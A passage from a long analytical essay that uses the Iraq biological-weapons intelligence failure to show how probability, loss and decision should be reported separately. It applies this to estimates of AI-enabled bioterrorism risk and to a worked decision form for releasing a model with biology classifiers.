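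Tetlock and Mellers want opposing camps to write down such answers before the evidence arrives, and to agree on tests that could change their minds. They don't expect this to convert anyone quickly, because each side can still find excuses afterwards. In a dispute about AI and bioterrorism, a sceptic might say that the laboratory was unrealistically well equipped, while a worried expert might say that the participants used the models badly. Both objections could be correct, so the two sides should raise them while designing the trial.

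## A failure worked through: the one percent doctrine and the Iraq weapons estimates

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 partly to remove biological weapons that turned out not to exist. Official investigators later interviewed the intelligence analysts and read their files, so we know much more about how this estimate went wrong than about most others. The analysts had underestimated Iraq once before and didn't want to repeat the mistake. They were also writing for an administration whose vice president had a rule about acting on very small probabilities.

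### The doctrine

In November 2001 George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. The journalist Ron Suskind described Cheney's reaction in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". He added that it was not about "our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

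Taken literally, the doctrine is a rule about action. Cheney didn't ask anyone to report a 1% chance as 100%. For many measures, 1% is also a good threshold. Finding and questioning the scientists would cost a tiny fraction of the loss from a nuclear attack, so it would be worthwhile even if the chance were much lower.

The rule fails for expensive measures. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of $1 trillion, and a measure costing $200 billion would halve the risk. At a probability of 1%, the measure prevents an average loss of $5 billion. An official who treats the attack as certain will think the measure prevents an average loss of $500 billion, and will adopt it. Cheney's rule, as Suskind reports it, leaves out both the cost of the response and the chance that it won't work. But even an official who took both into account would overvalue the measure a hundredfold, because the rule replaces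 a probability of 1% with 100%.

The response can also create dangers. Bombing a laboratory in Pakistan might have a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war. If officials treated that chance as a certainty too, the rule would both require and forbid the bombing.

Under the one percent doctrine, analysts' estimates stop affecting the response once the probability of a threat exceeds 1%. A discovery that cut the probability from 60% to 3% ought to rule out many costly measures, but the response would stay the same. Suskind wrote that the doctrine divided analysis from action. People who favour calibrated estimates also want to keep the probability separate from the loss, but they want someone to combine the two when making the decision, and Cheney's rule never combines them.

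It is unclear how far the doctrine guided policy. In Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind said that it shaped decisions up to and including Iraq, but Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the administration plainly didn't treat every 1% threat as a certainty. Officials must have had some other way of choosing which threats to act on. They told the public that Iraq had the weapons, not that a 1% chance of it was enough to justify a war. The intelligence agencies had given them an estimate that seemed to support their claim.

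### From "could have" to "has"

In September 2002 Senator Richard Durbin asked the agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. An estimate normally takes several months to write, but the agencies had to finish this one in about three weeks. Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the main conclusions. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They judged that most parts of its biological programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War, and that it had mobile facilities for making biological agents. They gave even odds that the programme included smallpox.

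After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for these weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological stocks in 1991 and 1992, and it found no evidence of mobile weapons laboratories. American forces had captured two suspicious trailers, but Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

President Bush appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. Its chapter on Iraq, the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, traces how the biological estimate became more certain, mostly because of one man's story. In 1999 the agencies thought Iraq was "probably" continuing to develop and produce biological agents. In December 2000 they reported that a credible source suggested it had produced some, but said they couldn't confirm this. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues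 to produce" at least three agents, and a year later the agencies stated that it "has" biological weapons.

### Curveball

The man was an Iraqi who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and claimed to have worked on mobile biological laboratories. American officials codenamed him Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Department, which sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him directly. The Defense Department's human intelligence service did not try to check his credibility, because it thought that was the analysts' job.

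Analysts had several warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 found him badly hungover and fluent in English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories took. The analysts discounted this evidence, partly because they thought Iraq might have put up the wall to mislead people studying satellite images. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his account.

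The most serious warning is disputed. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, reports that Tyler Drumheller, the head of the CIA's European division, said a German official had privately expressed doubts about Curveball in the autumn of 2002. Drumheller said he later told Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, that Curveball was probably a fabricator, and warned Tenet the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's story in a speech to the United Nations. McLaughlin and Tenet denied receiving such warnings. The commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin, but less sure how fully anyone had explained them. It found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed the doubts on to Powell.

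In the estimate, the agencies attributed their judgement about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. These were Curveball and three others, each of whom had supplied one report. The Defense Department had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw the report, and the analysts used it. Another took back his story after the war.

The probability depends heavily on the number of independent sources. Suppose analysts start with a 50% chance that the laboratories exist, and that a defector is three times as likely to describe them if they exist than if they don't. One defector raises the probability to 75%, and four independent ones raise it to about 99%. But another 99 reports from the first defector should add little, because someone who invented the first story could easily invent the rest. If he is the only source and investigators learn that he would have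 told the same story whether or not the laboratories existed, the probability falls back to 50%.

Analysts also misjudged what the failed searches showed. A CIA memorandum stated that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". If laboratories are well hidden, a failed search is weaker evidence against them, but it still isn't evidence that they exist. Suppose the chance that the laboratories exist is 50%, and that a search would find them one time in five if they did. One failed search should lower the probability that they exist to 44%. Ten would lower it to about 10% if each search had a separate one-in-five chance, but would lower it less if they all overlooked the same hiding place.

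### What the public version left out

The CIA published an unclassified white paper in October 2002, a week before Congress was due to vote on the war. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (Carnegie Endowment, 2004) compared it with the classified estimate. The white paper dropped the phrases "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings. "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological warfare] agents" became a plain statement that Iraq had them. The white paper also omitted the dissents of the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force, and in most cases gave only what "most analysts" believed.

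The white paper had no summary of the agencies' confidence levels either. In the classified version, the agencies said they had low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, whether he would attack the United States secretly, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. They thought he was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for now, but would probably attempt them if he feared an attack that threatened his regime. The white paper left all this out and added that Iraq could use biological agents against the American homeland.

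The white paper also omitted a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents, so not every change made the threat look worse. The commission attributed the lost caveats partly to administrative causes. The White House had requested a public paper in May 2002, months before anyone asked for the full estimate, and officials dropped phrases such as "we assess" when they tried to make the two texts agree. In a later analysis, *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados was more critical, arguing that evidence such as a July draft of the white paper tends to support the charge of political influence. The draft shows that officials were preparing a public case before the agencies had finished their assessment, but it does not show that anybody ordered them to remove the doubts.

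The classified version also had problems. The agencies called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think they trusted him. They stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that they knew less about the programme than they had before the Gulf War. The commission also found that headlines in the president's daily intelligence briefing were sometimes more alarmist than the articles beneath them.

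### Pressure, fear and ordinary mistakes

The main inquiries largely agreed that the work was flawed. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, and blamed groupthink. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the committee also found that the agencies hadn't adequately explained their uncertainty to policymakers. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published the same month, found no deliberate distortion by the agencies, but concluded that the British government's public dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. The Silberman–Robb commission blamed poor intelligence collection and analysis, and a failure to say how thin the evidence was.

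The evidence that politicians forced analysts to change their conclusions is weak. The commission questioned the analysts closely, and all of them denied it. The biological estimate also began to rise in 2000, before President Bush took office. But people may not notice, or admit, that they are adjusting their views to suit their superiors. One Energy Department analyst told the commission that, just before a war, the department hadn't wanted to announce that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some CIA analysts described managers who rewarded the consensus view and discouraged dissent. Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes two analysts who lost their positions after questioning Curveball's reliability, but they did so after the invasion, so their treatment can't explain the 2002 estimate.

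There is much better evidence that politicians overstated what the analysts had told them. In 2008 the Senate committee compared officials' speeches with the intelligence available at the time. Crail (2008) reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that several of the administration's specific claims had no support in that intelligence. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's chairman, said that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent.

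Fear of another miss also affected the analysts. Before the Gulf War, the agencies had thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 Iraq admitted to producing 30,165 litres. It had also come much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone had expected. The analysts were right to learn from these errors that Iraq could hide a large programme. But the commission found that analysts, "burned" by the experience, came to require proof that Iraq did not have such weapons, and dismissed signs that it had given them up.

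Analysts also told the commission that they had leaned towards a worst-case approach because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. This is the clearest sign in the Iraq case that a possible loss influenced a probability estimate. The agencies didn't disclose the approach in the estimate, so a president who added his own margin for caution would have counted the danger to the troops twice. By contrast, when the CIA's counterterrorism centre wrote about possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, it told readers that it had deliberately looked for connections. Nobody has measured how far the worst-case approach raised the weapons estimate, and the analysts insisted that they believed what they wrote.

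Many of the mistakes had no obvious connection to politics or fear. Army specialists did not know the requirements for the Iraqi rocket in question when they judged that some aluminium tubes were too precisely made for rockets. Analysts also built one uncertain judgement on another. A senior analyst of chemical weapons told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq had little chemical programme, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons "pushed" them the other way. If there is a 70% chance that Iraq has biological weapons, and a 70% chance that it would then also have chemical ones, this reasoning supports only a 49% chance of chemical weapons, but an analyst who treats the biological weapons as certain will put it at 70%.

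I would attribute the error in the biological estimate more to the failure to check Curveball than to pressure or fear. Without him, the agencies would probably have had little reason to move from saying Iraq "could have" biological weapons to saying it "has" them. Fear of another miss may explain why so many analysts were willing to believe him.

### Jervis's defence of the inference

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the agencies' central inference was wrong but plausible. Iraq had made such weapons, used chemical ones, hidden its programmes and obstructed inspectors. It seemed strange that Saddam Hussein would endure years of sanctions if he had nothing left to hide. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but probably wouldn't have led them to conclude that Iraq had no such weapons. He also doubted that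 political pressure was the main cause of the error, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held similar beliefs, and the CIA resisted pressure to find a close link between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

The commission partly agreed. It considered the analysts' original hypothesis reasonable, but objected that they had let it harden into a presumption and thought they should have come much closer to the truth. The agreement of foreign intelligence services is weaker evidence than it seems, because the services had shared reports and sometimes relied on the same sources without knowing it.

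Jervis's argument is most convincing for the broad claim that Iraq had kept some banned weapons, and less convincing for the claim about mobile laboratories, which depended heavily on one unchecked source. A careful analyst in October 2002 might have given a 60% chance that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas "high confidence" suggests about 95%. Both figures are illustrations, since the agencies gave none. An analyst who said 60% would also have judged a false claim more likely than not, but that alone wouldn't show that the analyst was badly calibrated.

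### The decision with numbers

To see whether a better probability would have changed the decision, we need the probability of an attack as well as the probability that Iraq had biological weapons, because the loss comes from an attack. Suppose that if Iraq had them, there was a 2% chance that within ten years it would use them in a mass-casualty attack or give them to terrorists who would. Suppose also that such an attack would cause a loss of $2 trillion. In this example, a war would cost $500 billion, counting deaths as well as money, and remove 80% of the risk, while UN inspections would cost $1 billion and remove half of it. All these numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out other reasons for and against the war.

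| Option | Cost | Average loss prevented if the chance of weapons is 60% | Average loss prevented if the chance of weapons is 95% | Loss prevented if an attack is treated as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | $1 billion | $12 billion | $19 billion | $1,000 billion |
| War | $500 billion | $19 billion | $30 billion | $1,600 billion |

On these figures, inspections are worthwhile and war isn't, whichever probability the agencies give. Even if everyone knew that Iraq had the weapons, war would prevent an average loss of only $32 billion. Inspections would be worth their $1 billion cost if the chance of weapons was above 5%, and at 60% they would be worthwhile even if keeping up military pressure on Iraq raised that cost to $10 billion. Under the one percent doctrine, both options look worthwhile, and war looks slightly better.

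The chance of an attack matters far more here than the chance that the weapons exist. With a 95% chance that the weapons existed, war would be justified only if the chance that Iraq would use them were about 33% instead of 2%. The agencies also had low confidence in their judgment about use, and the public white paper left out their doubts. Members of Congress who relied on it therefore got a firm answer about whether Iraq had the weapons but almost no help in judging whether it would use them.

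The effect of war on the risk matters just as much. The agencies thought Iraq would probably attempt secret attacks if its regime were in danger. Suppose that, if Iraq had the weapons, an invasion would raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack from 2% to 10%. War would then add $152 billion in expected losses if the chance that Iraq had the weapons was 95%, and $96 billion if it was 60%. Greater confidence that the weapons existed would then strengthen the case against invading.

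With other numbers, overconfidence can still change the decision. Suppose a smallpox attack could cause a loss of $20 trillion, the chance of use was 4%, and war would again remove 80% of the risk. War would then prevent an average loss of $384 billion at a 60% chance that Iraq had weapons, and $608 billion at 95%. Only the second figure exceeds the $500 billion cost of war, so the government would go to war because its analysts had left out their doubts about Curveball.

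Inspections could also have improved the estimate. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by March they had found no evidence of mobile laboratories. A few more months of inspections would have cost far less than an invasion. Supporters of the war replied that Iraq might be deceiving the inspectors again and that troops couldn't wait in the Gulf indefinitely. Those concerns were real, but they needed to be weighed against the chance that more inspections would show the war was unnecessary.

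### How far the comparison goes

The false alarm over Iraq's weapons doesn't tell us how often warnings about biological threats are wrong, although people who distrust warnings about AI-enabled bioterrorism could cite it as an example of experts exaggerating. It is a single case, and we remember it because of the war that followed. Before 1991, the intelligence agencies had made the opposite error and badly underestimated Iraq's biological programme.

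Most proposed safeguards also do much less harm than a war and are easier to reverse. Screening DNA orders kills nobody, and in the earlier example it was worth its cost at an annual probability of only 0.017%. A company can usually relax a restriction that proves excessive, as Anthropic did when it loosened its biology classifier for Fable 5 two months after release. Relaxing a restriction can't undo every effect, since a patient may have died waiting for a drug that it delayed. Still, the Iraq failure doesn't justify requiring evidence as strong for DNA screening as for an invasion.

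Sometimes failing to act is the irreversible choice. Once a developer publishes the full parameters of a dangerous model, it can't take them back, because anyone can keep a copy. A three-month delay for testing may be much easier to reverse. The comparison with Iraq becomes closer as the measures become more drastic. A government that wanted to bomb another country's data centres because of what that country's AI models might do would face many of the same questions about cost, retaliation and whether the attack would work.

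The evidence also differs, because researchers can test many AI models directly and repeat the tests, whereas American analysts couldn't visit Iraq's suspected laboratories after inspectors left in 1998. But researchers know much less about who would use a model to start an epidemic, just as the agencies knew less about Saddam Hussein's intentions than they thought they knew about his weapons. Even a convincing demonstration that a model can help novices wouldn't show who would use it to cause an epidemic.

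The United States held that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed. The commission accepted that this was American policy but objected when analysts used the same standard to decide what was true. A regulator can likewise require an AI developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, but a forecaster shouldn't conclude that the model is dangerous just because the developer hasn't proved it safe.

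Forecasters also need to trace claims back to their sources. Ten articles about the danger of a model may all depend on one company's test, much as a hundred reports about mobile laboratories depended on Curveball. Forecasters should also find out how hard people have been looking. The number of satellite images of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, but the analysts didn't know how much coverage had increased and took what they saw to be new activity. If an AI company searches twice as many conversations for biological misuse, it will probably find more cases even if misuse hasn't increased. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many conversations the company searched as well as how many cases it found.

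## Reporting probability, losses and decision separately

In 2002, American intelligence agencies declared "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Readers learned how sure the analysts were, but not what probability they had in mind, or what probability of Iraq using the weapons would justify a war. People reporting on AI-enabled bioterrorism can avoid this problem by giving the probability, the losses and the decision separately. Readers can then dispute one without guessing at the others.

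### Likelihood and confidence

US analysts now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose 2015 version links seven levels of likelihood to percentages. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. Confidence is separate and depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst could write: "An attack is very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on one source." An official should expect better evidence to move this estimate, but it could move in either direction, so low confidence is no reason to add ten percentage points.

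The IPCC also reports confidence separately from likelihood. It rates confidence on five levels, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree, and normally adds a likelihood only where the evidence is strong enough. Under that rule, nobody would publish a probability of AI-enabled bioterrorism. Officials still have to decide about DNA screening, so the intelligence practice of giving a likelihood and admitting low confidence in it is more useful to them.

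Like the IPCC's scale, ICD 203 wasn't designed for rare catastrophes. Its lowest level runs from 1% to 5%, so it has no term for Righetti's 0.15% a year.

Readers also misread probability terms. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed American volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities they thought the IPCC's authors meant. The answers were closer to 50% than the authors intended, even when the volunteers could consult the official scale. A 2014 study by Budescu and co-authors found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers did better when the sentence itself gave the numerical range next to the term.

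People may also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a worse outcome, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported in 2011. Someone who reads that a pandemic attack is "very unlikely" may therefore imagine a higher probability than the author meant, even if the author didn't exaggerate the risk. The minister who treats 1% as zero makes the opposite mistake. An author can't choose a word that corrects both readers, but can give them the number.

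### What "low" conveys

In its February report, Anthropic rated the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". ICD 203 would not allow an analyst to combine a risk level with a statement of uncertainty like this. The words also have no fixed values, so a reader can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

The word "risk" makes this worse, because it can refer to the probability, the harm or both. Anthropic has elsewhere called AI-enabled biological attacks "low-probability/high-impact" scenarios, which is clearer. The August report included a useful comparison, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Anthropic thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, and the highest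 probability it gave for such a catastrophe works out at 0.2% a year. Even at that low probability, the expected loss would be at least twice as large as in the comparison.

Probabilities stated in words also can't be multiplied. In February, Anthropic explained that a catastrophe from a novel weapon would need several individually unlikely events: an attempt to design one, success, and use. The combined probability of three such steps is 0.1% if "unlikely" means 10%, but 2.7% if it means 30%. The August report has the same problem with the risk from misaligned AI. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic set out that argument more formally than its others, but it still rated the factors in words.

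A verdict in words can at least state the likelihood separately from the evidence for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low in February. It adds that Anthropic's original evidence alone would probably not have supported that conclusion, and it relies partly on later tests.

European rules require more structure, but not numbers. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Developers who sign it must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". They must also leave a safety margin when they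 decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin belongs in that decision, as long as developers haven't already added one to the probability estimate.

### Between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the probability of each of the three steps in August. It gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. It gave a finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. It described 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the overall risk and cited other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the probabilities gives exactly these figures if there are ten potential attackers, since 10 × 1% × 1% × 5% is 1 in 20,000 and 10 × 10% × 10% × 20% is 1 in 50.

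The top of this range, 2%, is 400 times the bottom, 0.005%. If the estimator thinks the two ends are equally likely to be right, the calibrated probability is their mean, about 1%. Someone who wants a single figure might instead take the geometric midpoint, 0.1%, which is 20 times the bottom and one-twentieth of the top. But a decision based on expected loss requires the mean, and using it doesn't inflate the probability, even though it is ten times the midpoint.

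Equal weight on the two ends is a strong assumption, though, because it means that if one step is at the top of its range, the other two must be as well. If each step is instead equally likely to be at its top or its bottom, independently of the others, the mean is 10 × 5.5% × 5.5% × 12.5%, or about 0.38%, and the chance that all three steps are at the top is only one in eight. An estimator can defend either mean by explaining how the steps are related, and both are well above 0.1%.

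The arithmetic and geometric means differ greatly only when the estimates being combined are far apart. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, combined six estimates of the chance of a natural pandemic, which ranged from 10% to 30%. Their geometric mean was 22%, and their arithmetic mean is 23%. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collected estimates of the odds of human extinction from causes such as bioterrorism, asteroids and supernovae. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 0.00539%, about fifteen times the weighted geometric mean of 0.000365%. Those estimates concern different dangers, so they don't show which average is right, but they show how much the choice can matter for rare catastrophes.

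Reporting 2% as the estimate would inflate the probability, because it ignores every lower possibility. An estimator can report 2% as the top of the range, or argue from evidence that the range is too low. Mowshowitz does the latter, pointing out that the historical record of large nations suggests a much higher chance of an attempt when they believe they could succeed. Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These programmes may not be intended to produce anything worse than COVID-19. But if an estimator concluded from such evidence that each potential attacker had a 50% chance of trying, the mean with independent steps would rise from 0.38% to about 3.4%.

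An estimator can also allow for dangers that nobody has listed. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts can't yet list every possible catastrophe, partly because they infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that they systematically write and refine scenarios, then estimate the likelihood and damage of each, as an insurer would. If the estimator did this and estimated that the three-step account missed a quarter of the total risk, the 0.38% should become about 0.5%. In both cases the estimator raises the estimate without considering how bad the catastrophe would be.

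### A form for one release

The form below is for a developer deciding how to release a model similar to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged that this model couldn't replace the scarce specialists needed for a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that the human tests behind this judgment may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on help with chemical weapons. The form uses the August probability range as the risk before the release. It sets the loss from a catastrophe at about ten times either of two COVID-19 figures that Anthropic cites, $13.8 trillion in lost economic output worldwide and $16 trillion in total harm to the United States. The other figures are invented.

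| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and period | A novel biological weapon does at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19 within ten years. |
| Probability before the release | 0.38%, with a range from 0.005% to 2%. Method: three steps multiplied for ten potential attackers, with the steps independent. |
| What the release would add | We see a 20% chance that the model can replace scarce specialists. If it can, open access would raise the probability by half. On average, open access would therefore raise it by a tenth. |
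| Confidence | Low. No such attack has happened, and few experts have tested the model. |
| Losses, and who set them | Catastrophe: $150 trillion. Biology classifiers: $2 billion a year. Withholding the model: a further $12 billion a year. Our economists proposed these figures, and a panel of health officials and medical researchers revised them. |
| Threshold | 0.27% per decade for classifiers, and 1.6% for withholding the model as well. |
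| Evidence standard | We report that a model can replace specialists only if we think this more likely than not. We make no such finding here. |
| Decision | Release the model with biology classifiers. |
| What would change the decision | A trial that cut the 20% to 5% would make the classifiers too costly. One that raised it to 90% would justify withholding the model. |

The thresholds are based on the assumption that classifiers would prevent half of the added risk and withholding the model would prevent the other half. Each measure then removes 5% of the original probability. If the catastrophe would otherwise happen, that reduction is worth 5% of $150 trillion, or $7.5 trillion. Dividing $2 billion by $7.5 trillion gives a threshold of 0.027% a year, or 0.27% per decade. The next table shows how choosing a single figure from the range would affect the decision.

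| Figure used | Probability per decade | Average loss each step prevents in a year | Add classifiers? | Withhold the model as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.005% | $0.04 billion | No | No |
| Geometric midpoint | 0.1% | $0.75 billion | No | No |
| Mean, independent steps | 0.38% | $2.8 billion | Yes | No |
| Mean, equal weight on the two ends | 1.0% | $7.5 billion | Yes | No |
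| Top of the range | 2% | $15 billion | Yes | Yes |

A developer who used the midpoint would release the model without classifiers, and one who used the top would withhold it. If 0.38% is the calibrated figure, both decisions are mistakes: releasing without classifiers loses an average of $0.8 billion a year, and withholding loses $9.2 billion. The two means lead to the same decision, so the developer doesn't have to work out how the steps are related.

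The evidence standard and the decision are separate entries because a developer can adopt a safeguard without finding that the standard has been met, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

The entry for losses needs to name whoever chose the figures, because reasonable people will disagree about them. Classifiers may block research that would lead to medicines. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. In February, Anthropic wrote that it wasn't clear whether any way of reducing the novel-weapons risk to very low levels would be worth the damage to beneficial research. A medical charity could enter $10 billion as the cost of the classifiers, get a threshold of 1.3%, and oppose them while accepting every probability on the form.

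The developer must also state what it compares the release with. Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its models add beyond other developers' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The form uses the first, but a regulator considering a rule for all developers would need the second.

### The objection from false precision

Many people will object that such a form makes guesses look like measurements. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) said that the risk of AI helping people to obtain such weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics", and adopted a mostly qualitative standard instead. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton says that anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe, himself included, is "really just making a wild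 guess". The estimates do vary greatly. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

The objection is correct about the quality of the evidence. But a developer that declines to estimate the probability still has to decide, and its decision implies something about that probability. In the same document, Anthropic rejected stricter safeguards partly because they would "entail disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". Those benefits depend on how likely the harm is, so Anthropic must have had at least a rough view of the probability. Writing it down would have let others challenge it. By August 2026 the company was publishing numerical ranges for part of the threat, so the difficulty could evidently be overcome.

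A developer can start by checking whether the threshold falls within the plausible range for the probability. Suppose a measure costs $5 million a year and would remove 1% of the risk in the form. Its threshold is about 0.003% per decade, which is below the bottom of the range, so the developer should adopt it without choosing a single probability. A measure that costs $200 billion a year and removes 5% of the risk has a threshold of 27%, far above the top of the range, so the developer should reject it. The uncertainty matters only when the threshold falls inside the range, as it does for the classifiers. The developer then needs the mean or better evidence, since a developer who acted whenever the probability might exceed the threshold would in effect be using the top of the range.

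Vague words don't remove uncertainty, and they can lose information. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took several hundred thousand forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to coarser categories, including the seven in ICD 203. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so the forecasters had been making useful distinctions that were lost in the rounding. Their questions resolved fairly soon, though, and nobody knows whether estimates of rare attacks contain as much information. It is still reasonable to round 0.38% to 0.4%, since the second digit means very little.

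A headline writer may also shorten "0.4%, with a range from 0.005% to 2%" to "up to 2%", and readers may remember only the 2%. Authors can make this less likely by putting the mean first and the threshold in the next sentence: "We put the chance at about 0.4% per decade. Biology classifiers are worth their cost if the chance is above 0.27%." A journalist who quotes both sentences will report a small probability and a good reason to act on it.
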